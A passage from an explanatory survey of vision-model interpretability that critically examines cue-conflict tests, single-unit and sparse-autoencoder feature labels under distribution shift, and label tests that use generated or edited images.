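They also object to the inference, because a network may follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues even if it mostly depends on the other one in ordinary photographs. To measure dependence, they weakened one cue at a time and recorded how much accuracy remained. They shuffled the tiles of a 3-by-3 grid to disrupt the overall shape, or of a 6-by-6 grid to break up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges reduced texture, and converting to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 pictures in 16 categories. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

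| Share of accuracy kept after weakening | Overall shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP (transformer version) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50, a convolutional network, performed far worse when local shapes were broken up than when texture was smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence.

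The columns aren't directly comparable, however, because the changes differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured their strength on ImageNet pictures at nearly the same settings. The smoothing filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. So the network lost 20% of its accuracy when about half the texture was gone, and 72% when about four fifths of the shape was gone. If losses were proportional to the amount removed, which is only a rough assumption, removing all the texture would reduce accuracy by about 43%, and removing all the shape would reduce it by about 88%. Shape would still matter more, but by a factor of about two instead of three and a half. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling also creates new edges where the tiles meet, which might themselves disrupt the network.

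Another of their experiments avoids part of this problem by weakening two cues at once. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and close to zero when only colour remained. This makes it hard to maintain that ImageNet networks rely on texture alone.

The disagreement may be more about terminology than about the networks. In the cue-conflict pictures, "texture" includes fragments of outline, which Burgert and colleagues would call local shape. Both sets of results suggest that a ResNet-50 with basic training relies more on small pieces of a picture than on how they fit together. It kept 83% of its accuracy when the nine large tiles were out of order. Such a network could tell a dog from a cat by its snout, eyes or fur, without any unit that represents the arrangement of a whole head.

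The cues a network relies on also depend on its training data. When Burgert and colleagues ran the same tests on ResNet-50 networks, those trained on aerial photographs relied more on texture and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

### From class scores to single units

It would be a mistake to read the content of a unit off any of these class-level results. Suppose one unit responds to cat outlines and another to elephant skin, that both return 1 for the cat with elephant skin, and that

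cat score = 2 × (outline unit)

elephant score = 3 × (skin unit)

The elephant class scores higher, 3 to 2, so the network as a whole classifies by texture. The outline unit still responds as its label predicts, but its weight in the final sum is too small to decide the class. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier studies consistent with this, in which researchers found shape information in a network's later layers that didn't consistently affect its classifications. Conversely, a network could classify by shape even though each of its units responds only to a small fragment of an outline.

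Cue-conflict pictures can still test a unit if the experimenter records its activation and ignores the network's classification. For the dog unit, four pictures are useful: a dog's head with fur, the head with some other surface, fur on some other shape, and neither. If the activations are 10, 7, 2 and 0, the unit responds mainly to shape and slightly to fur. Activations can show a response to both cues, whereas a classification forces a choice between them. Texture in the background is still a problem, especially if the researcher averages a channel's activation over the whole picture instead of taking its maximum.

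In *Deephys*, Sarkar, Groth and colleagues (2023) effectively ran a cue-conflict test on single units. They coloured handwritten digits so that each digit always had its own colour, and trained a small network to recognise the digits. Two of its units, 2 and 34, both responded most strongly to pink fives. The team then reassigned the colours at random, so that pink now belonged to another digit. Unit 2 still responded to fives, with a maximum activation 71% as high as before. Unit 34 responded instead to whichever digit was now pink, at up to 84% of its earlier maximum.

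If only shape excited unit 2, though, a five in a new colour should excite it about as much as a pink one. The 29% shortfall suggests that colour contributes too.

### Tracing a misclassification with Deephys

Sarkar and colleagues built software, also called Deephys, for such comparisons. For each unit, it shows the most activating images from the training distribution next to those from another collection, and gives the ratio of the highest activations in the two collections. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, unit 15 responds to ancient buildings both in photographs and in the sketches of ImageNet-Sketch, with a ratio of 87%. Unit 7 responds to animals and birds in water, with a ratio of only 61%.

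These ratios need care because each depends on just two pictures, and a smaller collection tends to have a lower maximum even if the unit treats both styles alike. The top images can be more informative. For unit 177, the top sketches come mostly from different classes than the top photographs, so a label based on the photographs does not carry over to the sketches.

Sarkar and colleagues also calculate a score for how far a unit's preferences among classes have changed:

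1 − |ρ|

Here ρ is the rank correlation between the unit's average activations for the classes in the two collections. The absolute value is a flaw because a unit whose order of preference completely reversed would have a ρ of −1 and a score of 0, the same score as a unit whose preferences had not changed.

One of their examples traces a mistake by the whole network back to a unit. The ResNet-18 classified a picture of a bottle cap, repainted in the style of a painting, as a honeycomb. The analysis goes like this:

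1. Record the activation of every unit in the penultimate layer for the repainted bottle cap.
2. Divide each activation by the highest one that the same unit reaches on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so that units with different ranges are comparable.
3. Rank the units. Unit 243 comes first with 65%, followed by unit 63 with 55.3% and unit 206 with 54.8%.
4. Look at the ImageNet photographs that most activate unit 243. Most of them show honeycombs.

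Sarkar and colleagues conclude that unit 243 was mainly responsible for the error. That is plausible, but the ranking leaves out the weights that connect the units to the class scores. In this network a class score is a weighted sum of the penultimate layer's activations plus a constant, so unit k adds

(w_honeycomb,k − w_bottlecap,k) × y_k

to the lead of "honeycomb" over "bottle cap", where y_k is its activation. Suppose that unit 243 has an activation of 6.5 and a weight difference of 0.1, and that unit 63 has an activation of 5.5 and a weight difference of 0.3. Unit 63 would then contribute 1.65 and unit 243 only 0.65, despite its higher rank. Anyone with access to the network can calculate the real contributions, and these would settle which unit did most to cause the error.

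They wouldn't settle what unit 243 represents. If its content is *honeycomb*, it misfired for the bottle cap. But honeycombs are among the clearest examples in ImageNet of small cells packed side by side, and the unit may respond to that pattern wherever it occurs. Another mistake supports this second label. The ResNet-18 classified a sketch of a soccer ball as a honeycomb, and unit 243 was again among the most active units. A soccer ball has no wax or honey colour, but its surface is made of hexagons and pentagons. If the label *packed cells* is right, the unit responded correctly to the ball, and the error arose one step later, in the weights that raise the honeycomb score when the unit is active. Photographs of chicken wire and hexagonal bathroom tiles would help to decide between the labels, because they contain the pattern without the honeycomb.

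## Do the features found by sparse autoencoders keep their labels when the images change?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) partly to replace units that fit no single label with features that do. They can test these features in the same way as units. Gorton's curve features, for instance, had orderly tuning on drawn arcs. But an SAE has its own training set, often smaller than the network's, so a pencil sketch can produce activations unlike any the SAE learned to reconstruct, even if the network was trained on similar sketches. If a feature then responds unexpectedly, the cause may be the network, the SAE or the label.

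### Where an SAE can fail

In the ReLU version of an SAE, the encoder turns a layer's activations h into feature strengths f, and the decoder turns these into a reconstruction ĥ:

f = max(0, W h + c)

ĥ = D f + b

The columns of D are the dictionary directions. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, where λ sets the penalty on total feature strength. A Top-K SAE keeps the k largest entries of W h + c and sets the rest to zero, instead of using this penalty.

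On unfamiliar images, the reconstruction ĥ may be poor. A common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained,

FVU = ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h − μ‖²

where μ is the average activation in training. An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than guessing the average. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, use SAE features to adjust CLIP's classifications. They calculate the FVU for each image and go back to unadjusted CLIP when it is too high, because they regard the features as unreliable in that case.

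In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric cause, which they tested on language models. Ordinary inputs move a layer's activations mainly along certain directions, and the SAE's dictionary concentrates on those. Unusual inputs move the activations along other directions. As a simplified example, suppose photographs vary only along axes 1 and 2 of the activation space, and sketches vary along axes 1 and 3. A dictionary confined to the first two axes loses everything on axis 3. If sketched dogs and cats differ only along that axis, no feature can tell them apart. A real dictionary usually has more directions than the space has axes, so it should lose less than this.

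The firing threshold can also be wrong. In the ReLU version, feature i fires when wᵢ·h exceeds −cᵢ. Suppose wᵢ·h is between 7 and 10 for photographs of dog heads and between 0 and 3 for all other photographs. Any threshold between 3 and 7 separates the two groups. Suppose also that a drawing of a dog scores 4 and a drawing of a teapot scores 1. The feature fires for the drawn dog if the threshold is 3.5 but not if it is 5, even though the dog scores well above the teapot. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that SAE training doesn't calibrate these boundaries for data outside the training set.

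In a Top-K SAE, whether a feature is active also depends on the other features, because only the k largest pre-activations are kept. Zhang and colleagues give an example with k = 2 and three features whose pre-activations are 1, x + 2 and 2 − x. The first feature is active at x = −2 and x = 2 but not at x = 0, even though its pre-activation is constant. An image that matches none of the features well will usually still activate k of them.

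Finally, the label can be wrong even if the reconstruction and the threshold are fine. Suppose pencil hatching produces the same activations as fur. The SAE then rebuilds h perfectly and the "fur" feature fires strongly, but the picture contains no fur. A low FVU therefore does not guarantee that the labels hold. Lim and colleagues warn that their own remedy may change what the features mean, because it rotates the dictionary, and so the features' directions, towards the new inputs. It leaves f unchanged, so the same features still fire with the same strength.

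### Classifying sketches with thousands of features

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, measured how useful SAE features remain when the images change. They studied three networks: CLIP, DINOv2 (trained on a large collection of unlabelled images) and a ResNet trained only on ImageNet. For each network, they trained SAEs on its final-layer output for ImageNet's training photographs, then fitted one linear classifier to the SAE features and another directly to the network's output.

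Four other collections provided the test: 10,000 new photographs, 50,000 pencil sketches, 30,000 artistic renditions and 7,500 "adversarial" photographs, which are unaltered pictures chosen because an earlier classifier got them wrong. Each cell gives the percentage classified correctly from the network's output, then from the SAE features:

| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
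| ImageNet photographs | 83.2 → 83.8 | 79.7 → 81.9 | 80.1 → 78.3 |
| New photographs | 75.0 → 75.5 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 68.6 → 66.4 |
| Sketches | 62.2 → 63.4 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 28.8 → 25.4 |
| Adversarial photographs | 58.2 → 61.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 5.0 → 2.6 |
| Renditions | 75.2 → 66.3 | 57.5 → 55.8 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

Olson and colleagues' results only partly support what they call a striking finding, that SAE features generalise better than the original outputs. In the twelve comparisons on the four new collections, the SAE improved five results and worsened seven, including those of all three networks on renditions. Olson and colleagues also say that more tuning might have raised the scores of the classifiers without an SAE.

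The largest loss, almost nine points for DINOv2 on renditions, must come from the SAE step, since the network's own output supports 75.2%. The SAE was trained on photographs, which may explain some of the loss but probably not all of it, because results on sketches, which are also not photographs, improved by about a point. Retraining the SAE with renditions included would help show how much the training set matters.

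In another experiment, they fitted the classifier to the SAE's pre-activations, skipping the threshold that sets most of them to zero. This improved ImageNet classification for the sparsest SAEs, so the threshold had evidently removed useful information.

None of these percentages measures whether a particular feature kept its label. The classifier adds up thousands of features (about 12,000 for DINOv2), each with its own weight, and the total can be reliable even when the individual features aren't. Suppose 101 features vote on whether a sketch shows a dog, and each is right only 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Someone who saw only the 98% might wrongly conclude that each feature works well on sketches. Real features don't make independent errors, so combining them will raise accuracy by less.

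A fall in accuracy also does not show that any label has failed. A "fur" feature that does not activate on a line drawing without fur is consistent with its label, but a classifier that learned from photographs to rely on fur could misclassify the drawing as a result.

Olson and colleagues did study single features, but on ImageNet's own classes. They looked for features that fire for every class in a broader category and for nothing else. A whale feature, for example, would fire for orcas and grey whales, ImageNet's two kinds of whale, and for no other class. In layer 36 of DINOv2 they found 90 features that each matched a category perfectly, including features for whales, woodwind instruments and warships. Repeating this count on the sketches would test the labels directly, because it would show whether the whale feature fires for sketched whales and for little else.

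### Leaving one fish out

A collection of sketches is usually unfamiliar to the SAE and may be unfamiliar to the network as well. Zhang and colleagues changed only the SAE's training set. They used DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. They trained some SAEs on DINOv3's activations for all ten classes and others on its activations for all but one class, the tench (a freshwater fish).

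They then looked for features that could detect a tench. They ranked the features by how well each one picked out the class, selected the best few, and counted an input as a tench only if all the selected features fired. They scored the result with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of tench that the features detect):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

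For the ReLU SAEs, the best F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.74 when the training set contained no tench. Precision was still 0.94, but recall was only 0.61, so the features missed 39 of every 100 tench inputs. With a Top-K SAE, a single feature scored 0.98 when the training set included tench, but the best combination of features scored only 0.80 when it didn't.

The Top-K result shows most clearly how a group of features differs from a dedicated one. The SAE has a feature that can fairly be labelled *tench* when the training set includes tench, but when it doesn't, several features that respond to other things happen to overlap on most tench. ImageNet's photographs of tench often show an angler holding up the catch, so the overlap might be something like hands, greenery and a shiny surface. The other nine classes include chain saws and French horns, which people also hold. This is a guess, but it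 would explain the low recall, since a photograph of a tench lying on a table would lack some of these elements. Photographs of anglers holding other fish, or holding nothing, would test it.

Zhang and colleagues also used labelled images of tench to choose the features. The experiment therefore shows that someone with labelled examples can combine features into a fairly good tench detector, but not that anyone would have predicted this combination from the features' earlier labels.

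Tench are also the easiest of the ten classes to separate from the rest with a single flat boundary in DINOv3's activation space. That boundary misclassifies only about one input in 100,000, so a less distinctive class might be harder to recover from the remaining features. The loss was confined to the missing class, as the error for each of the other nine changed by no more than 0.012.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether features stay inactive when they should, using artificial activation vectors generated outside the region of the real data. The features selected for an Imagenette class all fired on only 2.2% of these vectors. But the vectors pointed in random directions, and there may be no picture that produces them, so features that did not fire on them could easily still fire for a sketch or an unfamiliar animal. When the researchers gave the artificial vectors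 more weight in choosing features, errors on real images rose from 0.041 to 0.066 for the ReLU SAEs and from 0.019 to 0.049 for the Top-K ones.

### A language model as the judge

Checking labels one feature at a time takes a lot of human work, so Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gave the job to GPT-5.5, a language model that also accepts images. They studied a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and fitted a Top-K SAE with 2,048 features to each of four layers. The test went as follows:

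1. For each feature, GPT-5.5 looks at the training images that activate it most and writes a short label.
2. The researchers collect three groups of 200 images. The first comes from 40 ImageNet classes. The second has a semantic shift, meaning new kinds of content, such as handwritten digits and medical scans. The third has a covariate shift, meaning familiar classes under new conditions, such as blurred photographs and artistic renditions.
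3. For each image and layer, they take the three most active features.
4. GPT-5.5 receives the image and the labels of these features, and decides whether each label fits.

The labels fitted ordinary ImageNet images more often than images from either shifted group, and the gap was largest in the later layers. Karmacharya and colleagues warn against concluding that the later layers cause the mismatch, because a difference that arises early in the network can carry through to the end.

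This test assesses single features more directly than Olson and colleagues' classifier does. A feature labelled "dogs" that fires strongly for an X-ray counts as a failure, whatever the other features do. However, with 200 images in each group, a gap of less than about six to ten percentage points in any one layer could be due to chance.

The judge also introduces distortions. Its instructions are to reject a label only when the label clearly doesn't fit, which favours vague labels. Of two sample labels in Karmacharya and colleagues' prompts, "vibrant yellow and orange colors" fits many pictures by accident, while "spiders on a spider web" fits almost none.

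This could produce a larger gap in later layers even if features in all layers failed equally often. Let q be the share of activations for which the feature does respond to what its label describes, and let g be the probability that the label fits a random image. If the remaining activations are random, then

agreement = q + (1 − q) g

Suppose q is 0.9 for ordinary images and 0.6 for shifted ones in every layer. Agreement then falls from 0.95 to 0.80 for a vague label with g = 0.5, and from 0.90 to 0.60, twice as far, for a specific label with g near zero. Karmacharya and colleagues report that labels become more abstract and high-level in later layers. If these labels also fit fewer images by accident, part of the pattern across layers could come from the labels. The researchers could estimate g, the rate of accidental fits, by asking the judge whether the same labels fit randomly chosen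 images.

The judge may also be less accurate on unusual images. If GPT-5.5 fails to recognise a badly blurred dog, it will reject the label "dogs" although the feature responded correctly. Because the same model writes and judges the labels, it may also repeat its own mistakes. If it labelled a feature "dogs" when the feature responds to fur, it will accept that label for every image of a furry dog. People could check a sample of the verdicts, or a different model could judge the labels.

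The judge also considers only features that fire. If the "dogs" feature doesn't fire for a sketch of a dog, the test doesn't count the miss. The test thus resembles a measure of precision without recall, and in the tench experiment precision was 0.94 but recall was only 0.61. Taking exactly three features per layer causes the opposite problem. Perhaps none of the 2,048 features suits a handwritten digit, but the test still counts the three most active ones, and their labels will probably not fit.

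Karmacharya and colleagues mainly wanted to detect unusual images automatically. They compared an image's feature strengths with the average strengths for the class the network predicts. Across eight collections with new content, a random ImageNet image scored as more typical than a random unusual one about 92% of the time on average. This is good evidence that unusual images activate different features, but not that the labels fail, because a picture of a handwritten digit should activate different features from a picture of a beagle even if every label is correct.

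### Rangoli, microscope images and raw activations

*Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (2026), by Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, is partly relevant to this question, but doesn't use SAEs. It compares the raw activations of the units just before the final classifier in two ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 (2,048 units) and MobileNetV2 (1,280 units). The familiar concepts were cats, dogs and cars. The unfamiliar ones were microscope images and rangoli, a South Asian art form with geometric and floral patterns. It used 100 images of each concept.

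For each concept, they averaged the activations and divided by the total, which gives every unit k a typical share Q(k). They did the same for each single image to get its shares P(k), and measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(k) log( P(k) / Q(k) )

A divergence of 0 means that the image's activation is spread across the units in the same proportions as the average. Because P and Q are shares, scaling every activation by the same factor, such as one half, doesn't change the divergence.

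Rangoli and microscope images matched their own averages much less closely than images of cats, dogs and cars did. The networks' classifications were also more scattered, with the five most frequent covering 37–63% of the images of each unfamiliar concept, compared with 89–99% for the familiar ones. Part of that difference arises because Ponde and colleagues merged breeds of cat and dog and types of car into broader groups when counting.

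The activations might also be less consistent because rangoli differ from one another more than photographs of cats do. In that case, even a network that responded accurately to every petal and line would produce more varied activations. A unit for petals, for example, would fire for floral rangoli but not for geometric ones, and its label would still be correct. A network trained with rangoli as one of its classes would be a useful control. If its activations for the same 100 images were much more consistent, the variety of the pictures couldn't explain the whole difference.

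A study of SAE features needs the raw activations as a baseline. If the features respond inconsistently to rangoli, the inconsistency may already be present in the activations the SAE receives. Ponde and colleagues also found that a change of conditions can affect the match between images of a familiar kind of scene. Road scenes from Turkey matched an average built from Indian roads less well than other Indian roads did, whereas standing cats matched an average built from sleeping cats about as well as other sleeping cats did. To test whether an SAE adds instability of its own, an experimenter could run such pairs of image sets through both the network and the SAE, and look for features that change between the two sets when the underlying units hardly do.

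## How are edited and generated images used to test a proposed label?

Existing collections of sketches or rangoli rarely contain the exact picture that would separate two labels. A text-to-image generator, a program that turns a written prompt into a picture, can often make one to order, and related programs edit a photograph on instruction. Tests that use these programs mostly follow the same procedure:

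1. Propose a label for the unit, usually from the photographs that activate it most.
2. Generate images of the named thing, or remove it from photographs that contain it.
3. Compare the unit's activations for these images with its activations for a control set.
4. Keep the label, revise it or drop it.

Generating an image of the thing a label names tests whether that thing is enough to excite the unit, and removing it from a photograph tests whether the unit still responds without it. These tests can give different results. If a unit labelled "dog head" responds to both heads and fur, a generated picture of a furless head excites it, but removing the head from a photograph of a dog may change its response little because the body still has fur.

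### Scoring a label with CoSy

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, put the label into a prompt for Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image generator, and average the unit's channel over each picture it produces. The control set consists of ordinary photographs, typically a balanced selection from the classes the network was trained on. If A₀ is the list of n control activations and A₁ the list of m activations for generated images, the first score is

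AUC = (number of pairs with a in A₀, b in A₁ and a < b) / (n × m)

This is the chance that a random generated image excites the unit more than a random control image does, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The second score is the mean activation difference:

MAD = (mean of A₁ − mean of A₀) / (standard deviation of A₀)

For example, suppose the dog unit returns 0, 1, 2 and 5 for four control photographs and 3, 4 and 6 for three generated dog heads. The generated image has the higher activation in 10 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The mean is 2 for the controls and 4.33 for the generated images, and the controls' standard deviation is 2.16, so the MAD is 1.1. If the 6 were a 60, the AUC would stay the same but the MAD would rise to 9.4.

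Kopf and colleagues checked the scores on output units, whose correct label is the name of their class. In four ImageNet networks, the average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for the correct names and 0.44 to 0.49 for random names. Generated images activated these units slightly more than real photographs of the same class did.

This check is fairly easy to pass, because a random class name is seldom a close alternative to the right one. *Dog head* and *fur* would probably both score near 1 for the dog unit, since a generator trained on photographs puts fur on its dogs and so confounds the two properties just as the photographs do. Separating the labels requires prompts for unusual images, such as a hairless dog or a fur hat. A label that is too narrow also scores high. If the unit responds to all dogs, generated beagles will excite it more than nearly any control image, and *beagle* will get almost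 the same AUC as *dog*.

For hidden units the correct label is unknown, so a low score could be due to either the label or the generator. Kopf and colleagues compared three automatic labelling methods on units in the second-to-last layer of six networks. Two of them averaged between 0.73 and 0.96. The third, MILAN, averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, but its labels include "white areas" and "similar patterns", which a generator can hardly draw. Kopf and colleagues reply that a good label should be understandable to people, but "white areas" is easy to understand and may well be right for some units. An experimenter could test that label without a generator by using a few white shapes.

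### How often a generated image makes the unit fire

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use a stricter measure. For each unit, they find the activation threshold that only 1% of ordinary photographs exceed. A label's activation rate is the share of its generated images that exceed this threshold.

Their method derived two labels for unit 162 of a ResNet-18 from the same top photographs. The activation rate was 0.98 for generated images of a "curly dense coat" and 0.26 for those of "small round beards", which favours the coat label. But 0.26 is still 26 times the rate for ordinary photographs, so something in the beard images does activate the unit. Perhaps about a quarter of the generated beards were curly. If so, the beard label describes something that often accompanies the unit's content, which could explain why the method derived it from the top photographs.

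For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Ji and colleagues report a mean activation rate of 86%, against 58% for the best earlier method. Part of this lead comes from how they calculate the mean. They average the rates of all labels, discard every label below that average, and average the rest. Discarding bad labels is useful, but it means the 86% describes only the labels that were kept. For example, four labels with rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.6, and discarding the lower two raises it to 0.85 without improving any label. Without the verification step, their mean was 73%.

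The result also depends on the images the generator was trained on. For a ResNet-18 trained on aerial images, the mean rate was 75.45%, compared with 84.40% for a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of everyday scenes. Ji and colleagues show that the generated images differ visibly from real aerial ones in perspective and texture, so a correct label such as *river* can fail because the generator draws rivers as seen from the bank. The lower rate may also have other causes, since the two figures come from different networks and the program that proposes the labels may be worse at aerial pictures. Real aerial photographs of rivers would help to separate these explanations. If they excite the unit and the generated rivers don't, the label failed because of the generated images.

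### Revising the label in a loop

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) also automates the last step of the procedure. Its program starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that excite the unit strongly and five chosen at random. A language model uses the names and their scores to propose a new label. The generator then makes five images of it, and the unit's average activation on them is the label's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the best labels, and the program selects the highest-scoring label.

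Unit 1255 of a ResNet-50 trained on Places365 shows the process:

| Label | Where it came from | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Pool table | Starting list | 0.88 |
| Dumbbell | Starting list | 0.72 |
| Flat surface | Round 2 | 0.11 |
| Weightlifting | Round 3 | 1.46 |
| Iron | Round 6 | 0.23 |
| Weight bar | Round 10 | 0.64 |
| Table-based exercise | Summary | 0.66 |

The low score for *flat surface* counts against the language model's hypothesis that pool tables and gym equipment have flat surfaces in common. The low score for *iron* suggests that the material doesn't matter either. The highest-scoring label still doesn't explain why the unit responds to the pool table. Since the network learned to recognise places, the unit may respond to the kind of room in which people exercise or play. Pictures of weightlifting on a beach and of an empty gym would test this.

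Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the loop tends to follow the best label so far and neglect a unit's other functions. Choosing the highest average can also produce a label that is too narrow. If the dog unit returned 10 for poodles, 8 for all other dogs and 0 for everything else, the loop would settle on *poodle*, even though *dog* describes the unit better.

They also note that neither AUC nor MAD passes all the sanity checks that Oikarinen and colleagues proposed, so they added a test without generated images. They used a model that matches pictures with text to rate how well each photograph in a large collection fitted the label, then correlated the ratings with the unit's activations. LINE's labels had an average AUC of 0.95 but an average correlation of only about 0.05, which accounts for well under 1% of the variation in activation. This was still the highest correlation of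 the four methods they compared. Even a correct label would not correlate perfectly, because the ratings are imprecise and most labelled things are rare. But a label can fit the images that excite a unit most and still predict very little of its response to the rest.

The loop raised the AUC from 0.90, for the best label on the starting list, to 0.95, but raised the correlation only from 0.045 to 0.047. Most of the improvement is therefore in how strongly the unit responds to generated images.

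### When the label and the test images have a common source

LINE searches for labels with the same generator that CoSy uses to score them, Stable Diffusion XL, so a label could score well because of a peculiarity in how that generator renders it. Zaigrajew and colleagues repeated the search with a different generator, FLUX. The average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93 and the correlation with ordinary photographs was practically unchanged, so sharing a generator evidently helps only a little.

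In Ji and colleagues' method, both the labels and the test images depend on CLIP. CLIP chooses the labels that best match a unit's top photographs, and Stable Diffusion interprets its prompts with a text encoder taken from CLIP. If CLIP associates the phrase "curly dense coat" with poodles in general, it may give that label to photographs of poodles, and the generator may then draw poodles for it. A unit that responds to poodles' faces would fire on these images, so the wrong label would seem to be confirmed. Switching generators doesn't solve this problem if the new one learned from similar captioned pictures. A person could avoid it by keeping only images that show a curly coat and no face, such as close-ups of a sheep's fleece.

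### Removing the named thing from a photograph

Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested some labels by having an image-editing model remove the thing named in the label from photographs that strongly activate the unit. Removing a volcano lowered the activation of the unit labelled *volcano* almost to zero, and the same happened with a steam train. The activation of a unit labelled *barometer* also fell, but not as close to zero.

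These results show that the unit's response depends on something in the part of the picture that changed, which may not be the thing the label names. An edit that removes a steam train will probably remove its cloud of steam as well, so a unit for steam would stop responding just as a unit for trains would. For the dog unit, removing the head is a poor test because it also removes the fur on the face. Keeping the head and replacing its fur with bare skin would be more useful.

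If the experimenter edits the photographs that activate the unit most strongly, almost any change is likely to lower its activation. A fair comparison would remove some other object of similar size from the same photograph. Zaigrajew and colleagues also report that the editing model sometimes left the object in place or altered unrelated parts of the scene. Some edited pictures had a different resolution from the originals, which may have lowered the activation by itself. For one unit, activation rose after one of the six edits. The paper presents individual examples, so it isn't clear how large the fall would be on average.

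### Units that fire when something is missing

All these tests look for something that excites the unit when it is present. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, study units that respond to an absence. By their definition, a unit encodes the absence of a concept in a picture if adding the concept would lower its activation. This requires a negative weight from something that detects the concept, together with a positive input from elsewhere. As an invented example, let c be the strength of Border collie features and l the strength of features of Leonbergers, another breed of dog, and let

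y = max(0, 3c − 2l)

A picture with c = 2 and l = 0 gives an activation of 6. Adding Leonberger features, with l = 2, lowers the activation to 2. The label *Border collie* would pass both kinds of test, because generated images of Border collies would all activate the unit and removing the collie from a picture would stop it activating. Neither test would show that Leonberger features suppress the unit.

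The label can also be plainly wrong. Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish pictures with a green pixel from those without one. The output for "no green pixel" receives positive input from red and blue pixels and negative input from green ones. The patches that activate it most are red and blue, which suggests the label *red or blue*. Adding a green pixel to the same picture shows that this label is wrong, because the green pixel lowers the output.

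To find out whether large classifiers contain such units, they took the 100 images that most activate each unit in a network's last layer before the class scores. They then pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner and recorded the average activation:

| Patch added | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
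| From the unit's most activating images | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| From the unit's least activating images | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

The random patches control for the effect of the edit itself, which the volcano test does not do. In the two convolutional networks, pasting in a random patch reduced activation by about 10%, while the least activating patches reduced it by 68% in VGG19 and 83% in ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues chose the latter patches for their low activations, but that alone does not explain the larger drop, because patches that merely failed to activate the unit would have reduced its activation no more than random ones did. In the examples Hesse and colleagues examined, units that matter for one class were often suppressed by closely related classes. For instance, Leonberger patches suppressed a unit important for Border collies.

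The absence of a feature can affect a network's output in practice. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it. They then applied a standard correction that discourages the network from using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. The corrected network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% when a patch was added, because its output for "malignant" still depended on the patch being absent. A second correction aimed at this dependence raised the 17% to 43%.

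### Predictions from logical labels

In 2020 Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas extended Network Dissection to label units with combinations of concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT, so a label can include the absence of a concept. They searched for the combination whose annotated pixels best overlap the region where the unit is active.

A logical label makes more detailed predictions about edited pictures than a single word does. Suppose a unit's label is *water and not blue*. Adding a brown river to a desert should activate the unit, and tinting the river blue should deactivate it. The effect of adding a patch of blue water beside the brown river is less clear. The unit's activation should fall if blue suppresses it, but should barely change if the unit just doesn't respond to blue water. Both kinds of unit are inactive where the water is blue, so a method that chooses labels by how well a unit's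 active regions overlap with the regions a label describes could give both the same label.

Hesse and colleagues tested labels containing NOT by pasting in patches that showed the negated concept. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.51 with these patches and 2.53 with random patches on the same units. In ResNet-50, it was 0.15 with either kind of patch. NOT in these labels therefore generally describes where a unit is inactive, not what suppresses it. This result isn't evidence against the positive part of the labels.

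### A baseball and a grey whale

An earlier test used an activation atlas, which Carter (2019) describes as a map of the combinations of activations that commonly occur in a classifier, with each combination shown as a picture. The part for the class "great white shark" contained water and triangular fins, but also something like a baseball. Carter suggested that the network confuses a baseball's red stitching with a shark's open mouth. When the researchers added a patch of a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale, the classification changed to "great white shark". The accompanying article, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, presents this as a misunderstanding in the model that the atlas can reveal.

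Hardly anyone would have predicted this result without the atlas, so it is good evidence that something about baseballs raises the shark score. It is weaker evidence about the mouth, because a baseball also has a round outline and a bright white surface, and pasting it in adds sharp edges. Testing a plain white ball and a strip of red stitching separately would show which of these features matters. The starting picture probably helped too, since photographs of whales and sharks both contain sea, and a small increase in the shark score may be enough to change the class. The test also concerns combinations of units and the final classification, so it doesn't establish the content of any single unit.

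### Editing a photograph to raise or lower one unit

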